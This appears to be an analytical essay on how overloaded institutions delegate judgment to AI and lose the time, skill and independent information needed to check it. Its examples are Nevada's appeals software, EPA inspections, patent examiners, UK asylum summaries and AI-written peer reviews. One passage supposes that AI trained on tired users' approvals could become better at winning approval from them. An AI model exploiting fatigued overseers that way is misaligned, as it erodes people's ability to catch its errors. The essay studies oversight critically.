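# Delegation under overload and the erosion of society's ability to check AI

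## What does it mean to lose the ability to check AI?

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor an AI system's output and step in when it is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and organizations that adopt AI commonly promise that a person will review the output before it takes effect. This review works only if the reviewer has the time, expertise and evidence to find mistakes, and several researchers now suspect that using AI reduces all three. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a central dilemma in which relying on AI may undermine the expertise people need to oversee it. The concern is greatest for overloaded institutions, because they have the most to gain from delegating work to AI and the least time to check it.

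### An appeals office in Nevada

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation handles the state's unemployment benefits. A claimant who disagrees with a decision can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing, takes evidence and writes a ruling. When the pandemic closed the state's entertainment and hospitality businesses in 2020, weekly claims rose from a normal 20,000 to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), and the backlog of appeals grew past 40,000. Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, doubted that more staff would fix this, because referees need specialised knowledge of state and federal law and are in limited supply. Overload here means what happened in Nevada, where the work that needed judgment exceeded the time and skill available to do it at the required depth.

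The department went to Google for help. The software reads the hearing transcript and documents, compares them with the law and earlier cases, and drafts a ruling for the referee to sign or rewrite. This is delegation, which means letting an AI system make or draft a judgment that a person used to form, whether or not a person still signs it. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for a state technology award, stresses that referees keep full authority over every decision. They do, but their task is now to assess a draft ruling rather than form a view themselves.

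At this point the check can become less thorough. Stanfield expected a referee to review a draft in three to five minutes, whereas writing a ruling had taken anywhere from 15 minutes to a day. In a later report, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a department spokesperson put the review at 10 to 30 minutes. It matters a good deal which figure is right. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, argues in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* that the system saves time only if the review is "very cursory".

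Next, referees lose practice. Stanfield told Route Fifty that referees would not have to research the law as intensively, since the software finds the relevant provision and the referee confirms it. But a referee who looks up less law gets less practice at noticing when a draft cites the wrong Nevada law, as the tool sometimes did in tests. More errors then end up in signed rulings. Because nobody noticed these errors, the office's figures show fast rulings and few mistakes, which is a good reason to delegate more. Skip Daly, a state senator who opposes the project, described the last step, saying, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

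Nevada has so far gone through little of this supposed chain. In 2025 the department's award entry and its officials described the tool as already working, with turnaround times down by up to 75%. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the department had been testing it on old appeals and would start using it in the coming weeks, after taking longer than planned to reach acceptable accuracy. It seems safest to treat the speed figures as test results or expectations. The delay is also slight evidence against the chain, since an office with strong reasons to hurry held the software back when its staff found errors.

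### Time, skill and independent information

An institution's checking capacity is the reviewer time, reviewer skill and independent information it can use to find errors in AI output. Independent information is information about the right answer that reaches the reviewer without going through the AI.

The Nevada referees know the case independently of the AI's draft because they sat through the hearing. A referee who heard a witness describe a layoff will notice if the draft describes a resignation, even at the end of a long day. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary has nothing to compare it with, however much expertise or time they have.

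Outsiders supply independent information too. A claimant knows what happened at work, and a claimant's lawyer may spot a bad citation. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can act on it. Elizabeth Carmona, an attorney with Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact, so if the software invents a fact and the referee signs off on it, the error might survive an appeal.

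The three parts recover at very different speeds. A manager can restore time within weeks by lowering quotas or moving staff, as long as there are qualified people to move. Skill takes much longer. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people develop working knowledge of a process only through use and feedback, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. An office that has lost the skill therefore has to let people do cases by hand again until they relearn it.

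Only some independent information can be recovered later. Someone can pull a hearing recording from an archive in an hour, but if no person attended the hearing, nobody can observe it firsthand afterward. Nevada could test its software on old appeals because referees had already decided them without AI. Once every ruling starts as an AI draft, there are no new unaided decisions to test against, and the old ones become less relevant as the law changes.

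### Counting the errors that nobody notices

A little notation keeps these things apart. It comes from Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more AI-assisted submissions than they can review. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output needs at full depth, and C the reviewer time available. Full review of everything is possible only if

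V × L ≤ C.

When V × L exceeds C, coverage, the share of the needed checking that reviewers have time to do, drops to C/(V × L). Suppose an office has 500 reviewer hours a month (C) and a proper review takes half an hour (L). It can properly review 1,000 drafts a month (V). If it receives 10,000, reviewers have three minutes for each, and coverage is 10%. Naito calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis", which is fair because offices rarely know their L, and the Nevada estimates of it range from three minutes to thirty.

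Coverage does not settle how many errors get through. For that, let p be the probability that an output contains an error, and d the detection rate, the probability that a reviewer notices an error that is there. Reviewers then find V × p × d errors and miss

V × p × (1 − d).

Three invented cases show how these quantities can pull apart.

| Outputs (V) | Error probability (p) | Detection rate (d) | Errors made | Errors found | Errors undetected |
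|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |

From the top row to the middle one, the AI's error rate falls by a factor of five, but undetected errors rise sevenfold. Reviewers are as inattentive in the bottom row as in the middle one, yet fewer errors escape than in the top row because the AI makes so few. Harm can therefore rise or fall when detection weakens, so a finding that people catch fewer AI errors does not by itself establish that anyone is worse off. For undetected errors to stay at 10 despite the larger volume and weaker detection, p would have to drop from 5% to about 0.14%, a 35-fold improvement.

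The column of errors found is in some ways the most worrying, since it is the only one the office can see. It falls from 40 to 30 while the true damage rises from 10 to 70. A manager who watches corrections per thousand drafts would see them fall from 40 to 3 and reasonably conclude that the software had become excellent.

Nevada's contract with Google has a version of this problem. It required state workers to judge 90% of the AI's rulings correct. If those workers caught only 80% of the wrong rulings and never rejected a good one, a measured error rate of 10% would mean a real rate of 12.5%. During testing, they could compare the AI's rulings with old ones, which should have helped, but in live use they will have only the hearing and their own knowledge.

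The formula counts a misspelt name and a wrongly denied benefit as one error each. It also doesn't account for what would have happened to the claimants otherwise. Each claimant faces a 0.7% chance of an undetected error in the middle row, against 1% in the top row. If the office would otherwise have left 9,000 people waiting for months, the larger total of undetected errors may still be the better outcome.

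### What "in step" would mean

The claim that the ability to notice errors shrinks as delegation grows could describe several patterns. The loss might be proportional, with each additional share of work handed to AI lowering the detection rate by a similar amount. Audits would pick this up early. The loss might instead be delayed. Detection would hold up for years because the reviewers learned the job before the software arrived, then drop when they retired, so an office could look successful long before the problem appeared. Bainbridge feared this in 1983, writing that the people monitoring automated plants, all former manual operators, were "riding on their skills".

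The loss might also be sudden, with little change until some threshold and then a collapse. Naito (2026) makes a related argument in *The Supervision Paradox*, that undetected risks build up and surface as "threshold shocks" instead of prompting gradual correction. But this argument concerns when the damage becomes visible, and detection could have been declining steadily all along.

Even if reviewer time is the only constraint, coverage does not fall in proportion to volume. In the office with 500 hours, it stays complete up to 1,000 drafts and then halves each time volume doubles. An office with slack can therefore delegate for a while without checking less. It could even check more, because a referee who no longer writes rulings from scratch could use some of the saved hours for review. Nevada DETR promises something like this when it describes referees freed for legal interpretation and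 for weighing the credibility of witnesses. Whether institutions use the saved time to check more or to get through more cases is an empirical question, but I suspect that overloaded ones will be under strong pressure to get through more cases.

### From Bainbridge to the "oversight paradox"

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. She saw that this arrangement undermines itself in several ways. Operators' skills decay without use, yet they usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the job calls for more skill than average. She also cited vigilance research showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a source on which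 very little happens. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the plant. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time.

Her most troubling point is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no clear basis for judging that a particular decision is bad. She called this an "impossible task". She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, and that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training because their operators get the least experience.

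Not all of this carries over to a benefits office. A referee who doubts a draft can set it aside until the next day, and Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Overload matters so much to the modern version of her argument because it takes away that time.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a version of this argument about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and ask a user for approval along the way. Its thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended use of these systems weakens the vigilance, judgment and domain skill needed to supervise them. It also adds a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train AI on human feedback and evaluate it by whether users approve. Tired users quickly approve fluent, confident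 summaries, so training on those approvals could produce systems that are better at getting tired users to approve their work.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent needs authority to act. They also cite growing reports of fading attention and early brain-recording evidence from people who wrote essays with AI. The first answer seems stronger to me, because self-reports and brain recordings do not measure whether a reviewer misses more errors than before, which is the question in dispute.

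A month earlier, in July 2026, the World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* had put the idea in its strongest form. It argues that people stay competent only through practice, that AI is now getting that practice instead, and that oversight therefore depreciates "in step with the system it is meant to control". It attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite other evidence against it, and partly to deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A third problem is that legal rules can require a reviewer to be present without ensuring that the reviewer could recognise a mistake.

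The article cites benchmark scores to show how fast AI is progressing, but it gives no measurements of oversight declining at a matching rate. It poses its example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and loses the feel for an omission, as a question to the reader. Its claim that capability and "oversight risk" rise together is plausible if risk is measured by the detection rate, but does not follow if risk is measured by undetected errors, as the bottom row of the table shows.

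These are arguments, and their authors mostly present them that way. Mitchell and colleagues label theirs a position paper, Naito describes a conditional proposition rather than a completed study over time, and Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood. The full loop also occurs only if overload leads to delegation, delegation weakens detection, and weaker detection lets through errors that neither the office nor anyone outside it notices in time to stop the next round.

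Even the first link is less clear than it looks. The department still had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals in early 2024, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. By that September, before the software had decided any live cases, the department's director was telling Gizmodo that the backlog had fallen from above 40,000 to below 5,000.

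## What do organizations do when work outgrows their capacity?

When Nevada received more unemployment appeals than it could handle in 2020, the appeals office let them wait. The delay hurt claimants but did little to weaken the office's ability to find mistakes, because a delayed case can still get a full hearing. Other responses to overload avoid delays by doing some of the work less carefully.

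### Seven responses to overload

The classic list of responses to overload comes from James G. Miller, who directed the Mental Health Research Institute at the University of Michigan around 1960. Miller thought that anything that processes information, from a nerve cell to a society, reacts similarly when messages arrive faster. Output at first keeps up with input, then levels off at a maximum, and finally falls toward zero if input keeps rising. In *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology* (1960), Miller drew on a survey of more than a thousand articles and complained that researchers kept rediscovering this curve under different names.

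Taylor (1971), in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, a review for Canada's Department of Communications, describes a physiological experiment in which a cat's motor neuron responded to every electrical pulse at rates up to 28 a second, every other pulse at 42 a second, and every fourth at 91. In another experiment, people made more mistakes as numerals appeared faster, until they were passing on less correct information than they had at a slower pace.

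Taylor had doubts about the theory because he found it unclear why output should fall instead of levelling off. Miller attributed the fall to people getting confused as they try to keep up, and said that coping responses, which he called adjustment processes, make the decline gradual. Taylor also cited experiments in which practice erased differences in reaction time that the theory predicted, so capacity depends partly on training.

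The curve is best taken as an analogy, since an office works differently from a neuron. The coping responses are useful even without the curve. Here is how they look in an invented benefits office, where caseworkers decide claims and a second officer checks the decisions.

| Response | What the office might do | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The officer skips some files | Those files get no check |
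| Error | The officer misreads a payslip and approves the file | The check happens but misses the mistake |
| Queuing | Files wait on the officer's desk | The check comes late but at full depth |
| Filtering | The officer checks only claims above a set sum | Smaller claims get no check |
| Approximation | The officer confirms that the form is complete without recalculating the benefit | Every file gets a shallower check |
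| Extra channels | The office borrows officers from another branch | Capacity grows if they know the rules |
| Escape | The office abolishes the second check | Checking stops |

Only queuing and extra channels preserve the depth of the check, and an extra channel helps only if it adds checkers. If the office borrows caseworkers instead, the same officer has more decisions to check in the same hours, so coverage falls.

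Filtering can be sensible. If most of the costly mistakes are in large claims, an officer who checks only those claims will catch most of the damage in a fraction of the time. But the filter may be wrong, or become wrong as claims change, and the office can't easily find out because nobody opens the files it excludes.

Queuing and extra channels also have a political disadvantage: people notice them. A queue brings complaints, and new staff need a budget. But nobody outside the office can see that an officer has stopped recalculating benefits, so a manager under pressure has some reason to prefer the responses that weaken checking, even if they never think of it that way.

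### Policy accumulation and policy triage

An agency, unlike a neuron, can usually choose what to ignore. The political scientists Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach and Dionys Zink have studied how government agencies make that choice. They begin with policy accumulation, the tendency of governments to adopt new policies faster than they repeal old ones. They measure it by counting combinations of a target, such as nitrogen oxide emissions, and an instrument, such as a ban.

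In the conclusion to their book *Triage Bureaucracy*, Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) report on policy growth in Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and the United Kingdom. Between 1976 and 2020, the six countries' average stock of environmental policies grew by 662% and that of social policies by 28.3%, while the resources for carrying them out stagnated at best.

The first figure does not mean that environmental agencies have nearly eight times as much work. Environmental policy was a young field in 1976, so growth started from a low base. The count also gives a narrow ban the same weight as a large licensing scheme. It may miss some of the burden, since policies can overlap and conflict.

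An agency with more work than it can handle turns to policy triage, which means carrying out some duties while neglecting, delaying or scaling back others. In *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage* (2025), the book's theory chapter, Knill and colleagues grade triage by how often it happens and how severe it is. An agency that postpones a report in a bad year does little triage, while one that routinely fails to carry out a legal duty does a lot. Agencies may favour the duties with the most impact, the easiest ones, or the ones politicians are watching, at the expense of others.

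Zink, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*, applied this scheme to 16 national agencies in all the book's countries except Portugal. Half the agencies dealt with environmental policy and half with social policy. They were chosen because they were responsible for the largest share of policies in their field. Of the 140 interviews conducted between February 2021 and May 2023, only 41 were with the agencies' own staff. The other 99 were with people such as local administrators, who provided background and helped cross-check what the staff had said.

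That cross-check matters because staff who want a bigger budget have a reason to say they are overwhelmed. Still, interviews are a weak way to measure how much work an agency has dropped. Zink and colleagues also could not isolate the effect of budget cuts, because every agency in the sample that had cuts was also taking on new policies.

They trace the differences between agencies to three factors. The first is whether politicians can shift the blame for failure. A minister who can blame the agency has little reason to fund it. Shifting blame is easier when another level of government or an autonomous agency does the work, and when ministers serve short terms, since the failure may appear only after they have left. The second factor is whether the agency can obtain more resources. To do so, it needs a coherent position, access to lawmakers and a public budget with room for more spending.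 The third is how committed the staff are to making policies work despite the overload. Staff who believe in the agency's purpose and regard a policy as their own will tolerate a lot before they neglect it.

All of this is plausible, but with 16 agencies and three interacting factors, almost any pattern would fit. Zink and colleagues call their approach "essentially explorative". Showing that new duties cause an agency to neglect old ones requires a comparison with similar offices that did not get the new duties.

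### The Acid Rain Program

The Acid Rain Program in the United States created such a comparison by accident. Congress set up the program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions from power plants, and assigned it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which works through ten regional offices. The first phase began in 1995 and covered 263 combustion units, mostly at the largest and dirtiest plants. These units were in only six of the ten regions, so the other four did not have to implement the program until the second phase in 2000.

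Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage*, used this gap to study inspections of plants unrelated to acid rain. Their data cover 4,338 sites from 1990 to 2001, all of which the EPA inspected at least once between 1985 and 2005. They excluded inspections done solely for the new program. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in the chance of an inspection in the six busy regions with the change in the other four. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and before 1995 their trends were very nearly parallel.

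In the first year, inspections in the busy regions fell slightly relative to the others. By the third year, the relative probability of an inspection had dropped by "about 22.6 percent", according to the draft. The unit is probably percentage points, because the study records whether the EPA inspected a site in a given year and estimates the change in that probability. If a region had been inspecting half its plants each year, a fall of 22.6% would leave it inspecting 39% of them, and a fall of 22.6 percentage points would leave it inspecting 27%.

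The figure of 22.6 also comes from a draft that did not yet have a conclusion. *Administrative overload and policy triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2025), the version published in the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, reports "a significant reduction" in inspections in its abstract but gives no size there. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than the figure.

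On-site visits fell most, while off-site reviews rose slightly, but not enough to make up for the lost visits. In an off-site review, officials typically ask the plant for data and examine it at their desks. A visit is slower and more expensive, but the inspector can see things that the plant has not chosen to report. The regions therefore gathered less independent information and relied more on information from the plants they were supposed to be checking.

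Kaplaner and colleagues tested several other explanations. Personnel records showed no significant difference in staff growth between the two groups of regions, so the busy ones had not received extra staff. State and local authorities did not increase their own inspections. The program had also introduced equipment that measures emissions continuously, which might have made some visits unnecessary, but the result held when the researchers excluded plants that fell under several programs including this one.

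The staffing comparison counts all EPA employees in a region, so it could miss a change in the number of air inspectors. The draft also calculates its margins of error as if the sites were independent, although the new duties fell on whole regions, of which there were only ten. Anything else that changed in a few regions after 1995, such as a director with different priorities, could explain part of the gap.

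The gap closed around 1999, a year before the other four regions had to join the program. Kaplaner and colleagues think those regions had started preparing early and were neglecting inspections too. But the gap would also have closed if the first six regions had learned to handle the program and resumed inspecting their old plants. We can't tell from the estimated gap alone whether the decline in inspections spread or reversed, and the difference matters a lot to anyone worried about a lasting decline in checking.

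Fewer inspections probably meant more air pollution in some places. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that plants cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. Multiplying that figure by the number of missing inspections would not give a reliable total, however, because regional officials may have stopped inspecting the plants where they expected to find the fewest problems.

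### Patent examiners with half the time

The acid rain study counts checks but can't show how many violations the EPA missed as a result. Research on patent examiners comes closer to answering that, because it tracks the decisions examiners made as their time per case shrank.

A US patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough to deserve a patent. The examiner must search for "prior art", meaning earlier patents and publications that might already contain the idea. The average examiner spends 19 hours on an application. The law presumes that the application is valid, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject it must grant it. Lack of time therefore pushes examiners toward granting patents.

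The Patent Office also gives examiners less time per application as they rise through the pay grades. An examiner of compound tools gets 19.7 hours at grade GS-7 and 10.2 at GS-14. For applications in artificial intelligence, the time falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications that the office decided between roughly 2002 and 2012.

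Examiners granted more patents after each promotion. The same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7 (the overall average was 68%). But promoted examiners also have more experience, which might make them more lenient or just quicker to recognise a good application.

Frakes and Wasserman compare examiners with their own earlier records, so the result can't simply mean that lenient people get promoted. Supervisors also assign applications largely at random within a technical field, so senior examiners don't systematically receive better ones. Examiners reach the same grade after different numbers of years, so Frakes and Wasserman can also compare decisions made at equal experience but with different time allowances. In that comparison, the rise shrinks from 18.6 to 10.3 percentage points. Something connected with years of service therefore explains a good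 part of the raw increase, but more than half remains. The paper gives the range as 10 to 19 percentage points, while Frakes and Wasserman's summary for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* gives it as 9 to 19.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Grant rates jump when an examiner is promoted, then drift down while the examiner stays at that grade. Experience builds gradually, so it is an unlikely cause of a sudden jump. The downward drift is mildly encouraging because it may mean that examiners are learning to work within the shorter allowance.

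Promotion also gives senior examiners the authority to sign off on their own decisions, first in part and then fully, so their grant rates might rise because nobody reviews those decisions. But with experience held constant, 6.6 points of the 10.3-point rise had already appeared by GS-13, before examiners gained any of that authority.

Granting more patents would not be a problem if examiners had previously been too strict. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply broadly similar standards and spend more on each application. After a promotion cut an examiner's time, the patents they granted were less likely to be granted abroad too. This is about as good an outside check as one could hope for, although foreign offices also make mistakes.

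The examiners saved effort in much the same way as the EPA regions. They searched less for prior art, so applicants supplied a larger share of the references in the patents they granted. They also issued fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources. In Miller's terms, this is approximation. The examiners still examined every application, and the office's records would still show an examiner's decision on each one.

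### Agencies that held up

Some agencies behave differently under pressure. Germany's Federal Employment Agency runs unemployment insurance and the short-time work scheme, which pays part of workers' wages when their employers cut their hours. Demand for both can surge in a recession, yet in their chapter *Germany* (2025), Knill and colleagues found minimal triage at the agency. It has a formal role in negotiating labour market programs with the federal government, so it can ask for resources before the work arrives, and it can move existing resources to where the pressure is greatest.

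Organization theorists call this spare capacity slack, meaning resources beyond what the current workload requires. Slack lets an organization handle a surge by adding channels instead of omitting work, but it is hard to defend in a quiet year, when it looks like waste. The employment agency's flexible resources are consistent with the idea that slack protects the quality of work, though they aren't a measurement of slack.

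Denmark protects its environmental agency with procedures that require policymakers to assess whether a new rule is feasible before they adopt it. In Britain, Knill and colleagues report in *The United Kingdom* (2025) that politicians have little opportunity to shift blame onto The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pensions, and that it does little triage. England's Environment Agency, which took on new duties while its budget shrank, triages often and severely. Triage is widespread in both sectors in Italy. *Italy* (2025), another chapter of the book, links this partly to unstable coalitions that produce more policy than the administration can absorb.

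These exceptions show that overload need not lead to neglect, but the Danish procedure and the German negotiations work mainly by preventing overload, so we can learn little from them about how an agency behaves once work has outgrown its capacity. Staff commitment is the factor that operates at that point, and it seems to wear out. In Germany, Knill and colleagues found compensatory mechanisms close to exhaustion and triage becoming more frequent and severe in most of the organizations they studied.

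### Do the costly checks go first?

The evidence for this is fairly good when the work is checking. The EPA regions cut visits and kept desk reviews, and the patent examiners cut their own searches and relied more on what applicants gave them. Both cut the more time-consuming part of the check, which was also the part that produced independent information. This may not be a coincidence, because finding something out yourself nearly always takes longer than reading what someone has sent you.

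It is much less clear that organizations cut checking before other kinds of work. Kaplaner and colleagues measured only inspections, so the regions may have cut other work, such as staff training, just as sharply. Patent examiners do little except check, so their reduced effort could hardly have shown up elsewhere. The interviews are mixed. An official at a German water authority told Kaplaner and colleagues that normal tasks had fallen behind, including reviews of whether holders of old permits still complied. Local environmental offices in Germany also made trade-offs that weakened monitoring and enforcement. But the higher-level bodies mostly put off long-term planning, and the social agencies often neglected prevention and support.

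Agencies may be cutting whatever they can drop without an immediate complaint, and much of checking can be dropped this way. An applicant who wants a permit will phone the office, and a minister who wants a report will phone the director, but nobody is waiting for a permit review or a long-term plan.

An overloaded office may start checking work less carefully long before it buys any AI software. If researchers later find its staff rushing their reviews of AI drafts, they need to know how carefully the same staff used to review work by people. Otherwise, they may blame AI for a decline in care that overload had already caused.

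## Do overloaded institutions turn to AI for judgment?

Overload can weaken checking even without AI, but the worry about AI also assumes that overload pushes institutions to hand judgment over to it. Nevada's officials gave their backlog as the reason for doing so. But an agency might also buy AI because it is cheaper than staff, because employees find it convenient, or because its rivals already have it. In that case, delegation could keep growing after the backlog was gone.

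If overload is the main reason offices turn to AI, the busiest ones should adopt it first and rely on it most, whereas if the main reason is convenience, nearly everyone should use it. A trial of an AI assistant in 12 British government departments fits convenience better. According to a written answer published by UK Parliament, adoption reached 83% within the first month and stayed at around 80%, and people saved an average of 26 minutes a day. It is unlikely that all 12 departments were overloaded. Still, people may accept help with general office work more readily than help with deciding a case.

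Some reasons for adopting AI have little to do with workload. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes public bodies introducing AI to standardise output as well as to save time. An agency with no backlog might still want its officials to treat similar cases alike.

### Asylum decisions in Britain

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its decision-makers may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more, then look up official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools meant to speed this up. The first summarises the transcript, and the second finds and summarises the country notes. An official still decides the claim, but the first tool takes over part of the judgment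 by selecting which parts of the interview to include in the summary.

In the pilot of the summary tool, officials who had summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. Those with summaries reviewed the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Officials reported these times themselves. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, so the pilots can't show whether busier units rely on the tools more.

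The quality of the officials' decisions looked much the same with and without the tools. However, specialists had read every summary before the pilot used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete.

That safeguard largely disappeared when the tools went into general use. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that all decision-makers had access to the search tool from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. The report says specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

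The percentage is uncertain because the Home Office has disclosed 203 checks but not the total number of summaries, as Illingworth (2026) explains in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Illingworth gets a similar share by assuming one summary for each of the 17,515 cases that the department handles in an average month. This probably overstates the total, because only 35,744 cases were awaiting an initial decision at the end of March. But even if the tool had produced a quarter as many summaries, specialists would have checked only about 1% of them, compared with 100% in the pilot. Of the 203 summaries checked, 45 (22%) failed, more than double the pilot's rate of 9%. The two rates may not be comparable, though, because a summary can also fail the live checks for not being useful.

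Most of the checking now falls to the official who decides the claim. In *Asylum*, a written ministerial answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) said that decision-makers must read all the evidence first. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is a little overstated, since someone who knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and officials in the pilot described the summaries as a refresher. But an official who reads the same 50 pages in two thirds of the time has less chance to notice what the summary left out.

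Overload better explains why the Home Office started this project than why it rolled out the summary tool. About 108,000 people were waiting for an initial asylum decision in March 2025, a month before the evaluation came out. A year later the figure was 48,758, 55% lower, according to the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?*. The department still went on to give the tool to every caseworker. By the end of June 2026, the Home Office counted 40,168 people waiting, the fewest since June 2019.

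Cost may explain some of this. *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results*, on the immigration law website EIN, reported the pilots alongside a planned deadline for asylum appeals. The government hoped the deadline would cut delays and accommodation costs. The government houses destitute claimants while they wait, so a faster decision can save money even when the queue is short.

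The pressure had also moved to appeals. Refusals rose from 46,000 in 2024 to around 80,000 in 2025, and the number of people waiting for an appeal doubled to just under 70,000 in the year to September 2025, according to the Migration Observatory's *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog*. *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* (Jones, 2026) reports that the appeals system held a record 90,341 cases by the end of June 2026. The summary tool can't have caused much of this, since it went live only in April. But by deciding claims faster and refusing more of them, the Home Office relieved its own staff and overloaded the appeals system, which is how people outside the department check its decisions.

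### Who decided to delegate peer review?

In academic peer review, a conference or journal sends each submission to several researchers, usually unpaid, who recommend whether to accept it. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* describes reviewers having to handle more papers in the same short review cycles.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) adds that reviewers increasingly use language models to manage this workload, but it cites earlier work for the claim and does not itself measure the link between workload and model use.

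The best-known figure on how many reviewers do this comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, where an estimated 21% of the reviews for the 2026 meeting were fully AI-generated. Naito takes the estimate from a news report in *Nature*, but it originated with Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes how the company ran its software on all the conference's public reviews, sorting them into five levels from fully human to fully AI-generated. The software classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all the reviews.

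As a control, Pangram ran the same software on reviews from 2022, and it flagged none of them as fully AI-generated. The 21% is therefore unlikely to be explained by human-written reviews being mistaken for fully AI-generated ones. The control is weaker evidence that the software can distinguish reviews AI wrote from scratch from those in which AI heavily rewrote a reviewer's own notes. This distinction matters because in the second case a person still judged the paper. Pangram also has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

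Emi argues from the scores that many reviewers did hand over the judgment. Reviews with more AI text tended to have higher scores, which one would not expect if reviewers were only using AI to word opinions they already held. This is a useful clue, but the pattern could also arise if reviewers who turn to AI are more lenient to begin with, or less interested in looking for faults.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, but those who let it write the whole review risked breaching the conference's code of ethics. After the complaints began, ICLR repeated that reviewers must disclose any use of a language model and are responsible for what it produces. Other conferences have gone further. The computer vision conference CVPR banned language models from review writing in 2025 and warned that offenders could have their own papers rejected, as *What Happens When Reviewers Receive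 AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (2026) reports.

Officially, a reviewer still reads the submission, forms an opinion and answers for it. Pangram's data can't show how long reviewers spent on this, or whether those who used AI had more papers than the rest. It is therefore hard to tell whether they used AI because they were overloaded or because it was convenient, since it saves time for a reviewer with two papers as well as for one with six. ICLR's organisers know who reviewed what, so they could compare AI use among reviewers with light and heavy loads.

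Britain's Home Office chose to delegate to AI and could have planned extra checks. At ICLR, individual reviewers made that choice, often without telling anyone, and the organisers could not take their use of AI into account when weighing the reviews.

### Does AI add to the load?

AI-written reviews create work for other people. Emi found that they were longer and often padded, and one author reported receiving 40 AI-generated questions from a single reviewer. Submissions could be a much larger source of extra work, because AI reduces the effort of writing a paper or an application more than the effort of judging one.

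The best evidence for this comes from preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025. Authors who adopted language models increased their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Total output grows by less because not every author adopts them. If three in ten authors adopted AI and each wrote 50% more, total output would rise by 15%. AI may not explain all of the adopters' increase, since researchers who are about to become more productive for other reasons may also be quicker to try new tools. The load was also growing before language models, because the number of scientific articles was increasing faster than the number of active researchers.

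Pangram classed 61% of ICLR submissions as mostly human-written and 9% as more than half AI text, though the organisers had already removed some fully AI-generated papers. AI may also help authors run experiments faster, which would produce more papers without leaving much trace in the wording.

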